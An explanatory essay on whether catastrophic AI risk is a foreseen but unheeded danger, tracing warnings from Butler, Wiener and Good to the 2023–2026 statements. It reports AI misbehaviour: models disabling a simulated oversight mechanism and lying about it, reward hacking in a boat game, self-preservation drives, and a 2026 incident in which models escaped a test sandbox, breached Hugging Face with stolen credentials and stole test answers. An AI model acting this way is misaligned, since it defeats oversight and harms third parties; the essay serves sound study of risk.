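# Is catastrophic AI risk a problem foreseen but not heeded?

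## What does it mean for a risk to be foreseen but unheeded?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or the systems' own actions. Scientists have raised versions of this concern since the 1950s, and in 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. To many people this looks like the start of a familiar pattern, in which experts foresee a disaster and those in charge do too little to prevent it.

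An unheeded warning, strictly speaking, is one that proved right and that people failed to act on adequately while they could still prevent the harm. Historians can identify such warnings after a disaster. They know that leaded petrol poisoned people, for example, so they can look up who warned of it, when, and what happened next. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can yet say that the AI warnings are right. If none ever happens, people may still argue about whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions worked. Researchers can already examine the narrower questions of whether the warnings were good enough to count as foresight and how far anyone acted on them.

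Policymakers have to decide before they know the outcome. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second International AI Safety Report. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Definitions

The threshold for calling an accident a catastrophe is partly a choice. California's legislators set a low one in Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law (AGORA, 2025). Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of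 its developer or user. A home-made pathogen that seriously injured 60 people could meet that standard. People who warn of extinction mean something far larger, such as an engineered pandemic that kills hundreds of millions.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today these include the newest flagship models of the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but in a few years other models will have replaced them. California's legislators needed a fixed threshold, so they chose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and told the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition every year.

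Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. For example, a software agent might copy itself onto rented computers around the world, so that the copies keep running after its operators shut down the original and nobody can find them all. Laboratory results so far are much less severe. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The researchers could still end the experiment whenever they liked, so they had not lost control.

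The definition of "loss of control" is disputed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions from laws, reports and research papers and found no common one. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include a system that deviates from rules its designers set. In the first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, control is lost only when there is no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues suggest using degrees instead: "deviation" for harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that they can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. Under the senators' definition, a warning about loss of control has arguably come true already, since chatbots have broken their makers' rules many times, but under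 the strict definition it has not come true and may never do so. Stix and colleagues fear that loose usage will lead to "crying wolf", and that people will then dismiss the serious version too.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including mathematics, law, programming and negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Stix and colleagues quote, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

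Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### What counts as foreseeing

A warning should count as foresight only if it comes from someone with relevant knowledge and says how the harm would come about, roughly when, and what action would help. If vague fears counted, almost every disaster would have been foreseen, and the word would be useless.

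"The machines will destroy us" meets none of these criteria. Suppose instead that a machine-learning researcher warns that developers train models on human approval, so the models may learn to win approval by hiding their mistakes. The researcher adds that this becomes dangerous once companies let models run important work with little supervision, perhaps within ten years, and that outside experts should therefore test models before companies use them that way. This warning might be wrong, but people can argue with it and act on it. Some evidence also supports its mechanism. In one experiment in Bengio and colleagues' survey, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct.

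People who study failed warnings give similar advice. After the first months of COVID-19, the political scientist Christoph Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, urged experts to spell out the consequences they expect and to make recommendations that officials can act on. A World Economic Forum article (2021) goes further and advises warners never to say "could", "might" or "maybe". That advice is doubtful for AI, because honest experts are often uncertain. The article's suggestion to give a probability and update it as information comes in is better, because a forecast such as "one chance in ten by 2040" expresses uncertainty without being vague.

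Timing is the hardest of the four conditions to meet for AI. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control unusually ambiguous. But people who warn of the risk can name a milestone instead of a date ("before AI systems do most AI research"), and later readers can check whether AI has reached it.

The list deliberately leaves out agreement among experts. Richard Clarke, a former US national security official, wrote a book with R. P. Eddy about accurate warnings that went unheeded. A review in Shelf Awareness (2017) mentions powerful AI among the serious risks the book covers. Clarke said at an MIT forum that people who spot a danger early almost by definition lack a consensus behind them, and decision makers respond by asking who else believes them (MIT News). He also described a "first occurrence syndrome", in which people dismiss a danger because it has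 never happened before. Both obstacles fit AI well, but a mistaken warner would face them too. To tell accurate warners from mistaken ones, Clarke looks at whether they give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong.

### Five degrees of heeding

A warning can take effect in stages. People notice it, accept it, promise to act, write the promise into law, and carry it out.

Suppose a traffic engineer writes to the town council about a sharp bend on the way to her son's school. She warns that drivers cannot see the kerb until they are 20 metres away and that a car will probably hit a child within a few years, and she says the council should build a raised crossing. The councillors notice the warning when they read her letter and put it on an agenda. They accept it when their own surveyor measures the bend and agrees with her. They promise action when the chair tells the local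 paper that the council will build the crossing. The warning reaches the fourth degree when the council passes an order requiring the roads department to build the crossing by a certain date, and the fifth when the crossing is there and drivers slow down for it.

Only the fifth degree makes the child safer. The others matter because they make the fifth more likely. A warning can stall at any of them, as when an order is not carried out for years, or skip one, as when the roads department builds the crossing without an order. The same degrees apply to AI companies. A safety framework, in which a company sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, begins as a promise. California's law now requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which moves the framework to the fourth degree. Reaching the fifth depends on whether the safeguards work. Preparedness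 means the rules, institutions, technical safeguards and emergency plans in place before a harm occurs.

Political scientists have drawn similar distinctions. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings of violent conflict, ask why policymakers notice and largely accept some warnings but ignore others, disbelieve them, or believe them and still do nothing. The crossing example is meant to illustrate the last case, since a council can agree with the letter and still build nothing.

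### Four outcomes

A warning may be right or wrong, and people may or may not act on it.

| | People acted | People did not act |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | Heeded warning: people prevent the harm or reduce it | Unheeded warning: the harm arrives, or people escape it by luck |
| The danger was not real | Costly false alarm: people pay for protection they did not need | Harmless false alarm: people ignore the warning and lose nothing |

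For AI, the record of laws, budgets and company practice can show how far the world has moved from the right-hand column towards the left, but the row is still unknown.

Some cases are hard to place in the table, for two reasons. First, when people heed a correct warning, the disaster does not happen, and the warning can later look like a wasteful false alarm. Second, many warnings only claim a probability, which a single outcome cannot refute. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) gives the example of someone who puts the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s at 7%. Nobody can prove that estimate wrong, because the fact that no such war happened rules out only an estimate of 100%.

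Whether people should have acted depends on what they could know at the time. In the simplest case, a measure is worth its cost *c* if it lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q* and (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a road crossing would cost a council £40,000 and cut the chance of a child's death over 20 years from 10% to 2%. If the council counts a death as a loss of £2 million, the crossing is worth 0.08 × £2 million, or £160,000. The council should build it, even though there is a 90% chance that no child would die without it. This calculation is harder for AI because experts' estimates of *p* differ by enormous factors, and the loss may include everyone's life.

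The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the best-known attempt to compare unheeded warnings with false alarms. It uses "false negative" for a real hazard that people were warned of and did nothing about, and "false positive" for regulation that turned out to be unnecessary. Most of its cases are false negatives, and it concludes, partly from a review of 88 alleged false alarms, that false positives are rare. This is limited evidence about AI, because the case studies were chosen on expert advice rather than at random, and they mostly concern pollutants and products to which people were already exposed.

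### Hindsight bias

Judging the present by past disasters is also difficult because knowing how things turned out changes how the earlier evidence looks. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes it as an inability to recapture the feeling of uncertainty that came before an event, and counts more than 800 papers on the subject.

Fischhoff's three experiments of 1975 started research on hindsight bias. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, which had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had really ended. Each of these groups was given a different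 ending, so the sentence was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also seemed more probable to students who had read them. Those told that the Gurkas had won gave that ending 38.4%, against 21.3% among those who did not know the result. In all 24 such comparisons across Fischhoff's events and groups, students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The endings also changed how students judged the evidence. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point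 scale, against 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkas had won.

Fischhoff next asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The gap shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.2. When he asked 94 others to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending, the gap was still 8.7 points. So the students misjudged both what they would have thought and what other people could have seen.

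Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. FORRT's replication atlas lists three attempts at the 1975 study, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered Brazilian study also called *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, is so close to the Brazilian study in topic and wording that the two may describe the same data. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports average estimates of 60.7% in hindsight and 49.5% in foresight. Participants who answered with hindsight first also lowered their estimates from 58.9% to 49.2% when asked for a foresight judgment. The bias is probably real, but its size varies a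 good deal, and an explicit effort to reconstruct the earlier view may help more than Fischhoff's results suggest.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced Fischhoff's work. In the *Hindsight bias* part of his collected papers, he recalls how she showed that people blamed commanders for missing signals that had been buried in noise. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote. A fair judge of an old warning therefore has to ask what else was competing for officials' attention, and whether equally confident warnings of the time came to nothing. Nobody knows how AI will turn out, so hindsight cannot directly bias judgments about it. The bias enters through comparisons with past cases. Someone who says that AI is the new leaded petrol is assuming that AI will turn out as petrol did, not just that the two are alike.

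### Binding constraints and how to find them

If preparation does lag behind the warnings, the usual explanations are uncertainty about the risk, commercial incentives, and a lack of political will. All three are surely present to some extent, so showing that one of them exists does little to explain the lag.

Development economists met the same difficulty with poor countries, where almost everything seems to need reform. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco argue that a government with limited political and administrative capacity seldom benefits from a long list of reforms and does better to find and relieve the tightest constraints. For AI, the binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would most increase preparedness if the other obstacles stayed as they are. If the town council has money and workers but no majority for the crossing, a bigger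 budget won't get it built.

One way to judge whether a risk has gone unheeded is to ask whether the obstacle blamed for inaction also explains why modest measures, useful on every view of the risk, are missing. Uncertainty gives a sceptic a decent reason to oppose a drastic step such as a halt to training larger models. It gives little reason to oppose a telephone line on which companies must report dangerous incidents, since the sceptic loses almost nothing if no one ever uses it. Uncertainty is therefore a good explanation if governments have taken the modest steps and only the drastic ones are missing, but a poor one if the modest steps are missing too. The test's weak point is deciding which measures count as modest. Critics may hold that even light rules favour large companies or harden into bad ones, and one has to answer them measure by measure.

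The comparison test is whether more got done where the obstacle was weaker. If the main obstacle is a lack of political will, bursts of public alarm should lead to new laws. If it is commercial incentives, developers under less pressure to sell should take more precautions. The cases compared always differ in other ways too. For example, a country with a small AI industry also has fewer people who understand the technology and fewer models to regulate.

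A suspected constraint can also be very hard to rule out. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, call this one of the thorniest findings from more than a decade of growth diagnostics, with lack of finance as their example. Lack of political will is at least as hard to rule out, since almost any failure to act can be blamed on it afterwards. There may also be no single binding constraint. If a door has two locks, someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was keeping the door shut.

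## What did people warn about AI before 2023?

Warnings that machines might escape human control are older than computers. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that people were making machines more powerful and more self-acting every day, and that "in the course of ages" humans would become the inferior race. He gave no date for this and no evidence beyond the progress of machines in his own time. He proposed destroying every machine at once, but nobody acted on the proposal. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the risk, starts with Butler's passage.

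Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, gave two talks in 1951 in which he predicted that machines that learned from experience would overtake human thinking soon after they got started, and would take control at some stage. He said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, but he proposed no precautions.

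### Wiener's article of 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a much more detailed warning. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture printed in the journal *Science*, disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and correct it.

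His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple one scores each possible move by adding up such things as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener concluded that they were no longer completely under their makers' control, even though people had chosen what to score.

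Wiener worried about machines' speed, though he did not claim they were cleverer than people and expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. People may be able to understand a machine's behaviour in principle, but only long after it has finished the task, when criticism is useless. He compared the makers of fast machines to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. In the same way, people might have a working off switch and not know when to use it. He therefore argued that human understanding must grow in step with the machine's performance.

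A second danger, which makes the first worse, is that a machine may pursue a goal different from the one its owner meant. If a bottle factory's program aims only at maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The same mistake could be fatal in a nuclear war. Nobody has enough experience of such wars to train a machine on, so programmers would have to use a war game with rules for winning. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "on points" at the cost of national survival.

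Wiener gave no date for any of this. The article's only forecast is about chess. Friends of his expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, and a computer reached that level in 1983, just within the range. His advice was also vague. He told scientists to be quite sure of the purposes they put into machines, and not to assume that the faster they rushed ahead, the better.

According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, which is dismissive of Norbert Wiener's prophecies, newspaper headlines treated him as a better-educated Samuel Butler. Wiener was more specific about war in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report. He wanted systems that would show leaders what happens if they push the button, and when not to push it. He said machines would take over only if people left the decisions to them out of laziness or cowardice. The magazine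 also asked Robert Fano, who ran MIT's largest computing project, whether anyone should halt computer technology. Fano said that would be like trying to stop a river, and that people should build dams to control the flow.

Burck (1964) was less worried in *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in *Fortune*. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. Burck called their case one-sided and based on supposition. He added that the existence of such warnings showed that people were unlikely to overlook them. This confuses the first degree of heeding with the fifth. His better argument was that competition would punish any firm that handed its judgment to a machine. Many people who warned about AI later have argued that competition instead pushes firms to hand over more.

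### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, published the most direct reply in *Science* in September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he adds, its output contains only what was put into it. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer wrote.

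Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their tone suggests. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either. It follows its instructions exactly, and the harm comes from how it derives subsidiary intentions from them, a step Samuel mentioned as a reassurance. Their main disagreement is whether a programmer who writes the rules can foresee what will follow from them.

Later systems mostly support Wiener on this point. In 2016 researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players did on average. Samuel could fairly say that the researchers had put in the points, but they had not put in the circling and discovered it only by watching.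 This was a toy example that harmed nobody, but it is very close to the victory on points that Wiener described.

Samuel also argued, Burck reports, that people will necessarily stay on top because teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have. His own research suggests otherwise. In his paper on the checkers program, he says he gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose weights he did not know, and that it learned in 8 or 10 hours to play better than he did. Modern developers understand even less of what their systems learn. The writer James Barrat says of GPT-3 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, that nobody planned many of their skills, such as writing computer programs (quoted in Gray, 2023, *The human era is ending*).

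Samuel allowed for one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Samuel was right about other things. Machines have surprised people without magic or a will of their own, and for decades the harm Wiener feared did not occur. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an old Wiener paper, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified. Given the evidence in 1981, that was a reasonable judgment of the damage computers had done, but it did not address the argument about understanding.

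### Good's paper of 1965

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. He gave the risk the argument that most later writers have built on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
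3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid growth in ability once machines improve machines), and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

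The first three steps are hard to fault, except that a machine could outdo any single engineer and still not match the thousands who design and make computer chips. The fourth step holds only if improvements do not get harder too quickly, an assumption Good did not state. Suppose the first machine gains 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never total more than 20. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the previous one, the total stays below *g* / (1 − *r*) as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 1 or more, growth has no such ceiling. Good had no way to measure *r*, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

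The danger is that the proviso in the fifth step may not hold, and many people who quote the passage, including Gray, stop just before it. The proviso is also circular, because Good hoped to learn from the machine how to control it, but people could rely on its advice only if they already had reason to trust it. He was serious about the point. In the next lines of the passage, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he finds it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom mention the problem.

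Yet the paper favored building such a machine. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one. According to Gray, Good thought these machines could solve society's problems, and would have to, to make up for the ones they created. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

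Good grew more worried with age. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) asked for an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained that turning off the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In 1998 he wrote of himself, in the third person, that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover.

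Good's colleagues took up the question briefly. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machines as intelligent as people. Their organiser, Donald Michie, was an old friend of Good's and included Good's paper in the readings. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found from the archives that they discussed real risks, such as the use of AI by political megalomaniacs, and then put off action on the ground that it was too early. She calls that reason disingenuous and thinks threats to their funding had a lot to do with the delay. The delay has some defence, because nobody in 1972 could have built safeguards for machines that did not exist. But the group could have named an ability that, once machines had it, would mean it was time to act, and they did not.

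### From Vinge to Asilomar

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the "singularity". In 1993 he argued that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought confining such a machine was impractical. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would experience a year in about half a minute of their time, and could use that year to devise "helpful advice" that would also let it escape. Vinge thought competition was too strong for anyone to prevent the singularity, and he hoped that enhancing human minds would be a safer route to it.

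Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had more influence in industry. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves and small groups might misuse them. He thought that computers powerful enough for such robots could exist by 2030, and he asked scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. The essay drew wide attention, but critics answered that he had ignored how societies adapt to and regulate new technology, and no field of AI research stopped.

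In 2008 two writers explained more precisely how AI could become dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to the goal. Even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, argued that a self-improving system might go from harmless to overwhelming too quickly for people to correct it, but he refused to predict when. He wanted researchers to work out how to build a "friendly" AI before anyone built a powerful one. The Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, attributed the danger to the AI's indifference to people, since it might have other uses for the scarce resources they need to survive. For years hardly anyone outside a small online community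 paid attention.

That changed with *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He combined Good's intelligence explosion with Omohundro's drives and added that a system might behave well while weak so that it could act freely once strong. Bostrom thought human-level AI had a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century, though it could come much sooner or much later, and he wanted research on controlling AI to stay ahead of research on making it more capable. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes how readers split. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book. Many leading AI researchers found its ideas implausible or a distraction from nearer problems, partly because the AI of the day could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

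Two public statements followed, both from conferences of the Future of Life Institute, a charity. The open letter of January 2015 asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It did not mention extinction, which helps explain why thousands of people could sign it, including many who disagreed with Bostrom. The 23 Asilomar principles of 2017 went further, calling for planning against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for developers to cooperate so that a race did not lead them to cut corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI were among the signatories. The warning had now been heeded to the degree of a promise, but the promise had no deadline and nobody to check it.

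By 2016, researchers had begun to turn the general worry about AI into practical problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written mainly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, asked how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase while crossing a room, or from covering up a mess to earn its reward. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned of automated fraud, hacking and drone attacks within about five years.

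### What people spent on safety

Despite the warnings, work on AI risk received very little money until the mid-2010s. The Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had small budgets funded by donors. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which distributed about $7 million among 37 research teams that summer. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that advises donors, estimated that the field spent roughly $2 million in 2014 and $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020.

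These figures are rough, come from people who wanted the field to grow, and leave out much of the safety work inside companies. They also depend on what counts as safety, because research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. Companies worldwide invested about $68 billion in AI in 2020, according to Stanford University's AI Index, though most of that had nothing to do with the most capable models. DeepMind spent several hundred million pounds that year. Safety got a small share on any of these comparisons, though it was growing fast.

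### What the early warners got right and wrong

The early warnings were most accurate about how AI could go wrong. Wiener warned about machines that follow instructions too literally and about a gap between their performance and our understanding of them. Both are now everyday problems in AI research. Good and Omohundro expected machines to interfere with their off switches, and the experiment in which some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism gives limited support to that expectation. The largest claims, about a runaway intelligence explosion and a permanent takeover, were still supported only by argument in 2022.

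The warnings were poor guides to timing. Good's date was wrong, Wiener and Yudkowsky gave none, and Vinge's range ends in a few years. Optimists about AI did no better. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. A policymaker in 1980 or 2000 who discounted the warnings because the machines kept failing to appear was making a sensible inference about timing, but the delay was not evidence about whether the mechanism in the warnings was sound.

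The proposed remedies were even weaker. Butler wanted to destroy the machines, Good hoped to ask them how to control them, and Joy wanted scientists to give up whole fields of research. Before 2015 almost nobody proposed a measure that a legislator could have put in a bill, such as outside tests before release or a duty to report accidents, so even a government that believed the warnings would have had trouble knowing what to do.

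The earlier warners came closer than the later ones to predicting what kind of machine would be built. Wiener worried about programs that learn, and Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's models. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed a new insight and that faster hardware would not solve. Developers instead made much of their progress by training neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing with ever more computing power. This also changed who needed persuading. Much of the advice of the 2000s suited a small team that would choose a machine's goals once, with care, but rival companies released the actual systems as commercial products to millions of people and replaced them every few months.

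## What have people warned since 2023, and what have they asked for?

The first big warning of 2023 was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the Asilomar principles, published it on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that all the important developers joined, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not arrange one quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that companies could keep selling their existing systems and doing other AI research.

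The signatories also wanted a regulator for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. A legislator could have put most of this in a bill, unlike almost all proposals made before 2015. Their account of the danger was much weaker. They listed propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization" without giving a probability or date for any of them, and did not explain how a larger model would escape control. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of their companies paused.

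Ten weeks later all three did sign a warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories wanted the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a "global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, thought that experts found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and it wanted them to see how many others were worried. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed at the start.

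The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety lists an unusually varied group of signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern neural networks work, as well as executives from Microsoft and Google, professors from Chinese universities, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, spoke of "guardrails" and new institutions, but the sentence that people signed named no measures, so a company head could sign it and start training a larger model without contradicting himself. The sentence also gave no mechanism or date, so it met only one of the four conditions for foresight, that the people who gave the warning had relevant knowledge. Its value was as testimony, because it showed in May 2023 that people inside the field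 worried about extinction too.

### A call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much stronger demand, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names supporters who seldom agree, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the three company heads who had signed in 2023, were not among the initial signatories. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the count later passed 134,000.

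The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The usual definition requires a system to be far better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks, so the prohibition would start sooner than many readers might suppose. The prohibition has no threshold that an inspector could check before a company starts training a model, and nobody has said who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Russell replied to the charge of extremism that this was not a ban in the usual sense, just a demand for adequate safety measures.

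The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% wanted to hold superintelligence back until scientists agreed that it was safe and 5% supported unregulated development as it stood. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the poll showed that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The 64% is better evidence for his view, because people who did not support unregulated development did not necessarily oppose a race.

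### Warnings from company staff

Employees had been leaving the companies with warnings for years. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In the summer of 2026, large numbers of staff began to give warnings while still employed.

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment. They found an unknown security flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There they stole the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in. This was a warning incident, a real event, smaller than a catastrophe, that demonstrates a danger people had warned about. Altman told interviewers that he had felt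 it "viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July staff from several rival companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They mainly feared that AI systems would design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta, whose leaders had not taken part in 2023.

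Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later. TheZvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared an early count of signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 4% had signed, though a much larger share of the best-known people had. The other 96% may have disagreed, or nobody may have asked them, so a watchdog group's founder went too far in seeing "strong consensus" in the list.

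Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned in September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X that drew over 115 million views, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

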